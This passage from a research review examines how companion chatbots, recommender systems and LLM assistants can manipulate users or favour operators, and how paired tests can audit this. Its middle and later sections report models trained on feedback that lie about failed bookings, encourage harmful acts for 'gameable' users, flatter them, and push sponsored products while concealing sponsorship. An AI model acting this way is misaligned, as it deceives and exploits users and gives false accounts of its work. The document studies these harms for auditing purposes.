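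The one app without this pattern shows that it is avoidable, but doesn't prove that the other apps' business model causes it. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some of the clinginess may come from a character's script rather than the company's choices.

In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral farewell, they stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average. The effect size for messages was 1.31, far above the usual threshold for a large effect. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

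The analysis pointed to anger as a reason users sent extra messages under all the tactics, and to curiosity as a reason after the "one more thing" message. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the chats that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that three quarters of the users had said again that they were leaving. An operator would therefore be badly wrong to count the extra time as a sign of satisfaction.

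Another 1,137 people read the same manipulative messages or a neutral farewell and rated how they would react. The message that described grabbing the user's arm raised the intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. The curiosity message scored 43, which was statistically no different from the neutral farewell. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it did not measurably reduce their goodwill toward the company. The aggressive version in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment sold more plans, whereas here the curiosity message kept people longest.

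### What carries over to a personal assistant

Random assignment works well for studying assistants too, as the farewell experiment shows. The finding about backlash also applies to them, so complaints and cancellations are a poor measure of steering, because a sensible operator would avoid the versions that provoke them. An assistant's claims can also be checked against facts. If it tells a user that only two rooms are left, someone can look at the hotel's availability a few hours later, much as Mathur and colleagues did with the timers.

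Dark patterns are much harder to count in assistants than on web pages. Anyone can archive a web page and show it to a journalist or a regulator. An assistant generates its reply for one person, partly from what it remembers about that person, so an auditor who opens a new account will get a different reply. De Freitas and colleagues used new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats couldn't affect the replies. This made the audit cleaner but removed the history that distinguishes a long-running assistant. They found that the curiosity message worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute chats, which shows that it doesn't need a long relationship to work, but not what an assistant could do with one.

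The crawl also depended on shops using similar words for the same trick. An assistant can word the same push differently each time, or steer without any telltale wording. If it always picks the airline that pays a commission when two flights are equally good, no single reply contains anything from the taxonomies. The steering appears only in the total, when that airline gets 100 recommendations out of 100 instead of about 50. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that memory and long conversations let small nudges build up. Some researchers train detectors on assistants' replies, but a detector that reads one message at a time would miss this kind of steering.

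Taxonomies also classify techniques without establishing who gains from them. On a web page, it is usually obvious who gains. A pre-ticked box for insurance, for example, earns money for the shop. With an assistant, a flattering reply may have no commercial purpose, because training that rewards replies people like can produce flattery by itself, while a plain list of hotels may be ranked strictly by commission.

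Finally, these experiments measured single decisions. Luguri and Strahilevitz recorded whether people accepted one plan, and De Freitas and colleagues recorded what people did after saying goodbye once. Neither experiment could show whether people's preferences changed, and an assistant that advises someone for a year has far more time to change them than a checkout page does.

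## Can recommender systems change what people want?

A recommender system is the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next. Like a personal assistant, it repeatedly advises the same people on behalf of a company that earns more from some of their responses than from others. Companies usually judge it by engagement, meaning clicks, likes or time spent. The system can raise engagement by getting better at guessing what people want, or by changing people so they are easier to satisfy. For example, a reader with wide tastes in news is hard to predict. If a month of football stories turns that reader into someone who follows a single club and clicks on almost any story about it, engagement rises.

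### How an engagement reward can favour changing the user

The risk comes from a feedback loop. A recommender's suggestions affect people's interests, their interests affect what they click, and their clicks determine what the system learns to suggest. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that an incentive to exploit this loop can exist even when the system can't learn to respond to it. A program trained only to predict the next click gets no information about how today's article affects next week's clicks, so the incentive stays hidden.

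Krueger and colleagues built a small game to find out what leads a program to influence its own future rewards. The program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program rewarded only for the current round should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of these populations learned to cooperate. Each program still learned from the current round alone, but the selection between programs favoured those whose earlier moves had raised their later scores.

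The same thing happened in their simulated news service. They assumed that seeing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers who dislike the top article come back less often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. They found that a change in the training method can enlarge this drift while the stated goal stays the same. The drift itself proves nothing, because they had built it into the simulation. Their remedy, repeatedly moving the programs between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from users it had shaped, worked in the small games but failed in the news service.

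This matters for assistants because companies also select between versions. An operator that tries twenty versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest sales after three months is doing something similar, even if it trained each version only to give a good next reply.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies systems that optimise directly for the long term. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. The program in this study made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source, and was rewarded for clicks. There were five types of user. The "strong left" type, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the others.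 In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made partisan users more partisan, a simplified version of an effect found in earlier field research on social media.

The program learned a strategy with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user clicked more often than before.

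A rough calculation shows how this strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose eight opposing articles are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article from 40% to 75%, the maximum in the simulation. Showing those eight loses about 2.4 clicks, but the higher rate then adds about 5 over the last 15 recommendations. The program did not polarise centrists, since doing so would not have increased clicks. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not included in its training.

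A cruder program, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, performed about as well. So the tampering was barely necessary, yet repeated training runs kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change preferences. This definition is clear, but the comparison it requires can be made only in a simulation.

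In both studies, influence on users was a by-product of optimizing for clicks or accuracy. An operator could also deliberately reward a system for influencing users. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to move users' political beliefs, but did not claim that any platform does this. The operator of a shopping assistant could reward it for making users prefer one airline.

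### Predicting a shift before it happens

A company that can predict how a new recommender would change people can decide not to release it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a method to predict such changes from records that platforms already keep.

1. Collect past interactions: for each user, the lists of items the system offered and the item the user picked each time.
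2. Train a model to estimate the user's preferences at the next step from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule that connects them to choices, in which people usually pick the items they value most but sometimes pick others. They adjust the model until its estimated preferences, put through this rule, reproduce the choices people really made.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the model predicts a choice, the choice joins the history, and the process repeats. The result is a forecast of how the user's preferences would move.
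4. Compare the forecast with a "safe" shift, a path the preferences could take without giving cause for concern.
5. Train the recommender again with a penalty for moving people away from the safe path.

The comparison in the fourth step uses this distance:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$, described by its features, and $u_t$ is the user's preferences then under the new recommender. Multiplying them gives the item's value to the user. The second term is the value the same item would have had to the user on the safe path. Suppose that after a year of recommendations, a traveller picks a luxury hotel worth 8 points to them, but it would have been worth only 3 on the safe path. That choice adds 5 to the distance.

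The researchers used two safe paths. One simply keeps the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the "natural" shift, the way preferences would have developed without the system's influence, which they approximated with a recommender that offers items at random. The recommender then has to maximise

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right]$$

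where the two weights $\nu$ set how much the safe paths count. The formula adds terms where one might expect it to subtract a penalty, but apart from scale the two come to the same thing. An item earns a high score only if the user as changed by the system, the user at the start and the user on the natural path would all value it.

All three counted equally in the experiments. Carroll and colleagues also simulated the users, so they could compare estimated preferences with true ones. The table gives total scores per simulated user for recommenders trained directly on these users.

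| Recommender | Value to the user as changed | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. With the penalty, it served all three sets of preferences fairly well. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls slight but a company that depends on engagement would notice.

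A real company would have to train and evaluate with the learned model, because it can't look up its users' true preferences. Carroll and colleagues tried that too, and the penalised recommender again scored much higher than the unpenalised one. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's value by natural preferences at +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. The ranking was right, but an auditor who looked only at the unpenalised recommender would have overestimated how well it served its users.

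Companies already build some of these tools for other purposes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that predicts a user's response to an item based on a history of 150 earlier steps. Its training data came from the logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. The model's predictions serve as a source of reward for training other systems. A simulator like this could help forecast harmful shifts, but it can just as well help find whatever raises engagement.

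### The baseline that nobody observes

The method's weak point is the natural path, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Carroll and colleagues had to use a random recommender as a substitute for having no recommender, but a random feed also influences people. A year of random videos would presumably leave someone with different tastes from a year without videos. Their records also begin after earlier recommenders had already influenced the users. The researchers designed a second model that works backwards to a user's initial preferences, but it depends on the same kind of data. With real users, a company can check whether the model predicts choices, but not whether it estimates the underlying preferences correctly.

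The simulation also made manipulation easy to find, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately included regions of taste in which users were more predictable and so more profitable. They say that not every real setting will have such regions.

For a personal assistant, "without the system" is even harder to define. An assistant that suggested random insurers would be useless. As with the choice of control group, a more sensible baseline is the same assistant without the operator's commission, a version that an operator could create.

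The natural path isn't always the right standard, even when it is known perfectly, because the method also flags changes that people welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. The meta-preference approach, which asks users which changes they want, would address a different part of the problem.

### When the system can influence its own reward

Two years later, the same group asked whether any training goal avoids the problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that most training methods assume fixed preferences. In their model, a person's preferences are part of the situation, and the system's actions can change them. An action then has no single correct score, because the person may judge it differently before and after the change.

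In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer and he gives each later one +100. Over two steps the scores add up to zero, and from three steps on the total is positive, so the system gains by converting him. Once converted, Bob is satisfied with the outcome, though it would have appalled him at the start.

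The paper compares eight possible goals, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by changing the person, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The person is held to old wishes |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
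| The person's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the sets the person could come to have, none of which may be worse off than without the system | If they disagree, doing nothing may again be the only option |

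The fourth goal closely resembles the natural-shift standard of 2022, so the group was criticising its own earlier proposal. Using the person's initial preferences has an odder flaw. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable, because it ignores his later wish to stop.

The user in the earlier example asked for help spending less on travel. An assistant rewarded for the user's satisfaction at each moment could earn more reward by giving them a taste for business class. An assistant that always followed the original request would still be booking the cheapest seat after the user's income had doubled.

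Shortening the period over which the system collects reward helps only in some cases. It rules out slow plans, and it leaves too little time for plans that lower reward at first to make up the loss, as with Bob. But clickbait raises reward immediately, and the user loses trust later. A longer period takes that loss into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. Carroll and colleagues also study a simple class of cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher average reward, influence becomes the best strategy over a long enough period. They conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive to influence people.

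### Do real people change?

In all these simulations, the researchers decided how easily users change. Only experiments on people can show whether those assumptions are realistic.

The earliest experiments were about ratings. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues had users of the film site MovieLens re-rate films. Next to some of the films, the site displayed a predicted rating that was deliberately one star too high or too low, and users' new ratings moved toward it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found the same effect in three laboratory experiments with television shows and jokes. The more they distorted the displayed rating, the further people's own ratings moved, though the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

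That is a warning for any assistant that tells users how much they will like something. But people may have rated a joke higher only because they had no firm opinion and relied on the number on the screen. Neither study shows that people went on to want different films.

Meta and academic researchers ran much larger experiments during the 2020 US election. They altered consenting users' feeds for three months and combined records of what those users saw with surveys of their opinions.

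In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the changed feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly. In a companion experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed all reshared posts. People then saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

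In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources, from about 54% of posts to 36%. They found no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures. The results were precise enough to rule out effects as small as 0.12 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect.

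*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested politically slanted recommendations on a video site built for the study, with real YouTube videos and a YouTube-like interface. Across four experiments, the researchers gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant changed what people chose to watch but had little effect on their policy opinions. The exposure was brief, though, and the researchers acknowledge that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

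Two experiments on X did find changes in attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was done without the platform's help. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms either up or down in their feeds. Moving these posts down made feelings toward the other party warmer by a little over 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and moving them up made feelings colder by about as much. The experiment was too short to show whether such changes last.

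*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. For instance, they were about 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize the issues Republicans care most about. Their party allegiance and their feelings toward the other party did not change significantly.

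Switching people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no comparable effect, apparently because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. This is carry-over, an effect of earlier treatment that persists after the treatment has changed. It could also plausibly explain some of Meta's null results, since those experiments switched off the algorithm for users who had had it for years.

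### Why attitudes move less than exposure, and what a null result means

A platform can change what people see overnight, and its logs record the change almost perfectly. Attitudes are harder to change, because politics makes up only a small part of most Facebook feeds and people also hear about it from television, family and friends. Most American voters also had firm views of the candidates by the autumn of 2020. Surveys are noisy, so a small change in opinion is harder to detect than an equally small change in clicks.

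Much of this protection may be missing when someone asks an assistant about travel insurance. Few people have strong, long-held views on insurers, and the assistant may be the only source they consult. The rating experiments fit this guess, because people's opinions moved easily when they weren't strongly attached to them, but none of the feed experiments tested it.

The null results make it hard to believe that three months of an ordinary Facebook feed causes large changes in the average American's political attitudes. They are also evidence against the broader claim that a recommender quickly changes everyone who uses it.

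These experiments provide much less evidence about slow effects. Suppose a feed moved some attitude by 0.03 standard deviations a month. After three months the shift would be 0.09, too small for the echo-chamber experiment to rule out. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would exceed 0.7 after two years. It might just as well level off or fade, and a three-month null result is consistent with all three possibilities.

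Averages also hide effects on small groups. If a feed shifted 2% of users by half a standard deviation and affected nobody else, the overall average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. Each experiment also changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone around them kept the usual one, so none could measure what happens when a whole society uses the same algorithm.

The control group can also be a problem. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, so the control group's feed was not quite the usual one.

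### The same incentive in chat models

Chat models can learn from engagement too. Many chatbots let users rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and this feedback is free, plentiful and closely tied to whether people come back. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on this feedback.

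The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and a second language model generated their reactions. Training then made well-received replies more likely and badly received ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. The conversations covered 28 situations of four kinds: therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about a risky action, and political questions.

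Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model came to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see that and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather.

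That result assumed that all users reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore split the users in the therapy conversations into "gameable" ones, who give positive feedback to harmful replies, and others who don't. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved badly only with them. The same model gave sensible advice to a user who came across as independent.

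This would hardly show up in an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found no increase after training, and in the 2% case they found no difference from the original model. An assistant with months of stored memory would have far more information about its user than the short descriptions in this experiment provided.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking scenario it taught the model to stop lying and instead discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

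These results show what such training can produce, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. The simulated users rewarded harmful replies by design, and Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice about risky actions unrealistic. The conversations lasted one or two turns, so the experiment studied winning approval rather than slowly changing what someone wants. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to show more harm. The models are also old now, although the same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

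*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) revisited three of the four kinds of conversation and included both gameable and non-gameable users in each. It found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the environment's design. The 2024 result therefore doesn't apply to safety training in general.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the models trained on the winners. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasoning. After that version, the share of Llama 3.1's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The paper stresses relative increases, but the absolute ones are small. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained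 model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Social media posts, where the audience rewarded engagement, changed more. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in posts by the other model, Qwen3, but fell in Llama's.

Chat logs from real users suggest why rewarding engagement is risky. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Conversations also continued longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. This is only a correlation, since people who are already absorbed may be the ones who draw out such messages. But training that rewarded long conversations would reinforce these messages either way.

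A related failure occurred in a deployed product on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which probably amplified the problem, although several other changes may have contributed. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial seemed to like it.

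OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that people later regret, for the same reason it helps against clickbait. It protects less against influence that leaves people content, as Bob was with his conspiracy theories.

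## How can a test show that an assistant favours its operator?

An assistant can please its users while putting its operator first, and a tester can seldom detect this from a single reply. The tester can learn more from a paired test, which sends the same request many times and changes only which answer earns the operator money. If the recommendations shift toward whichever answer earns money, the user's interests can't explain the shift, because they stayed the same.

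### From mystery shoppers to software

The idea comes from audits of human advisers, in which trained people pose as customers and follow a script. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent such shoppers to financial advisers and gave them different portfolios to present. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that advisers could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others, such as a diversified set of low-fee index funds, would earn an adviser little. The advisers tended to encourage the profitable mistakes, and they recommended funds with higher fees even to shoppers who presented the diversified, low-fee portfolio.

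Those researchers had to vary the client because they couldn't change how an adviser was paid. Someone who controls an assistant's instructions can change the payment itself, and can send exactly the same words to exactly the same model hundreds of times. The procedure is simple:

1. Fix the request, the facts about the user, and the list of options with their prices.
2. Write two sets of instructions that differ only in which option benefits the operator.
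3. Run each version many times in fresh conversations. Models choose their words partly at random, so one request can produce different recommendations.
4. Have someone, or another model, record what each reply recommends without knowing which instructions produced it.
5. Compare the rates.

### Working out the difference

Suppose several airlines fly to Lisbon. A tester sends a travel assistant the same request 400 times with instructions that mention no commission, and it recommends one particular airline 120 times, or 30%. In another 400 runs, the instructions add that this airline pays the operator 5% of the fare. The assistant recommends it 176 times, or 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

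To see how much of that could be chance, the tester calculates the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{400} + \frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{400}} \approx 0.034$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.6 pp, to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 7 to 21 pp. Zero is well outside it, so the sentence about the commission almost certainly changed the advice. Narrowing the interval to 2 pp on either side would take about 4,400 runs of each version, which would be impractical with mystery shoppers but is fairly easy with software.

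The interval covers only this one request, though. Testing 40 different requests ten times each would give better evidence of how the assistant behaves in general. The tester would then have to treat the request as the unit of analysis, because replies to the same request resemble one another, and counting all 400 as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) presents such a test for online travel agencies, which can currently measure whether their assistants sell but not whether they steer. One language model, told that it was selling for commission, wrote messages recommending travel packages. A second model, playing the traveller, read either the sales message or a bare statement of the package's facts and rated how the offer came across, such as how risky or urgent it seemed. A fixed formula turned those ratings into a yes or no.

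The sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs with one traveller model, and by 3 points across 270 pairs with another. In the second run, eight simulated travellers accepted the package only after the sales message, and none accepted only after the plain facts. If the message made no difference, each of those eight would have been equally likely to accept only after the plain facts, and the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 in 256, or 0.8%. This calculation, called McNemar's test, ignores the pairs in which the traveller made the same decision both times.

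Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra "commission-steered recommendations" per 100 sessions, but that overstates it. In the 143 cases, the traveller was already close to the line between yes and no, so the rate across all customers would presumably be lower. The control message also contained no sales language, so the difference includes the effect of enthusiastic writing as well as that of the commission. An equally polished message written without the commission in mind would be a better control.

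### A flight at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on many more models, 23 in all, and distinguishes seven kinds of conflict between a user's interests and an operator's. The first version of the paper dates from April 2026, so even the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are no longer the strongest available.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave the model hidden instructions to act as a flight-booking website's assistant and to favour three sponsoring airlines, which they chose at random. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model saw two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one costing between $1,200 and $1,500 and another costing between $500 and $699. Most models often recommended the sponsored flight, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

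The instructions also included a fact about the customer, such as that they were a neurosurgeon or worked full-time in fast food. Almost all the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Even a surgeon gets nothing for the $700, though the money may matter less to them. On average, the models still recommended the sponsored flight to customers who seemed poor 49% of the time. A personal assistant's stored memory would usually include its user's job, and later paired tests vary that memory too.

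The researchers then stated the user's wealth and the size of the commission (1%, 10% or 20% of the fare), and fitted a formula to the models' choices:

$$\text{log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, $w$ is the user's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. Log-odds express a probability on a scale where effects can be added. A large $\beta$ means that the model's choice depends strongly on how much the extra cost matters to this user, and a large $\gamma$ means that it depends strongly on how much the operator earns. For Gemini 3 Pro, $\beta$ was 2.57 and $\gamma$ only 0.01. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission rate.

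Commissions can still bias an assistant's recommendations even when raising them has no visible effect. Some models were already recommending the sponsored flight almost every time, so a higher commission could barely increase that rate. A tester who only raised the commission from 1% to 20% could see no difference and wrongly clear the assistant. Switching the commission to a different option is a safer test than changing its size.

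In a second experiment, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline and asked to book it. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in up to 94% of replies. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time.

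In a third set of tests, the models had instructions to promote certain sponsors when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Some users wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services. Others were short of money for rent or a car repair, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The models always attempted the maths problem themselves, but many added an advertisement.

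| Behaviour | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one | 18–51% | 0–4% | 3–34% | 93–97% |
| Did not reveal the sponsorship | 81–99% | 95–100% | 65–74% | 35–38% |
| Promoted a study service | 0% | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| Promoted a payday lender | over 60% | 0–1% | over 60% | over 60% |

The first two rows count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and the ranges cover different types of customer and, for most of the models, different amounts of reasoning. A single score would not describe these models fairly. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never pushed the sponsored flight or the loans, but when it did mention the flight, it almost never said who was paying. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about sponsorship but also promoted sponsored options the most.

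These experiments measure how far a model will comply when an operator asks it to favour sponsors. They are not evidence that any real booking site gives such instructions. An operator could instead tell the model to act only in the customer's best interests, but Wu and colleagues found this unreliable. Given that instruction, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, yet GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

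### Asking for a table first

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and on two older OpenAI models from the original study. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of runs on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. So the behaviour isn't limited to the models Wu's group tested.

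They also tried four things a user could add to the request. The most effective, a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, cut the rate from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models.

The likely reason is that a table puts $1,350 next to $600, which leaves little reason to recommend the first flight. The trick should therefore work best when the sponsored option is plainly worse. It can't expose a commission that only decides between equally good options, or restore a flight that the search system removed. It also doesn't help someone who isn't comparing products. The payday lenders came up in 958 of 1,000 replies from the downloadable models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues don't expect better-informed users or price-comparison sites to solve that.

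Their replication also shows how errors can arise when a language model judges what each reply recommended, as one did in the original study. In a first attempt, the judge had too little room to finish its reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as unclear. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65% for a comparable model. Another mistake was to show the judge the model's private reasoning along with its answer. Because the word "sponsoring" appeared in the reasoning, the judge classed the sponsorship as disclosed to the user, and the concealment rate came out at 3% instead of the published figure of about 96%. Either error would have made the models look far better than they were, and neither produced an error message. Reading a few dozen replies by hand would probably have caught both.

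### An advertisement next to a medical question

In the flight experiments, the operator openly told the model whom to favour. *Ad-verse Effects* (2026), a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested the weaker influence of an advertisement placed next to the question. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 33 physician-written clinical cases to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case came either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient and the possible treatments stayed the same.

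Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. In four combinations of case and model, the share went from 0% to 100%. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, notes that the advertisement described the drug but did not ask anyone to recommend it. It also reports an effect of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models, between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models.

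The advertisements mostly moved the choice from one acceptable treatment to another, and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A doctor checking the answers one at a time would have found nothing wrong with them. The influence was visible only in comparison with the version without advertisements. The answers contained few clues to it. In a subset where the models wrote freely, 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for the other responses.

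It is harder to tell whether the advertisement influenced the models through its commercial interest or through the information it added. A model might lean toward any drug it had just read a favourable paragraph about. Giving the models the same paragraph without the label, or an advertisement for the rival drug, would help to separate the two. The test also used one question per conversation and placed the advertisement directly in the prompt, while a company might keep its advertisements out of the text that the model reads.

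### What would the assistant recommend with no operator?

The drug test also shows why a paired test needs a measured baseline. In the main experiment the models chose among four drugs, so random choice would have picked the advertised drug 25% of the time. The models chose that drug 35% of the time even without an advertisement. A tester who skipped the advertisement-free runs and compared the 47.6% rate with 25% would have reported an effect almost twice as large as the real one.

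Models favour some brands before any operator gets involved, perhaps often because those brands appear more in their training text. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models strongly favoured well-known drug brands over products with the same active ingredient, without anyone paying for the recommendations. In a simulation, those choices substantially raised the cost of the medicines.

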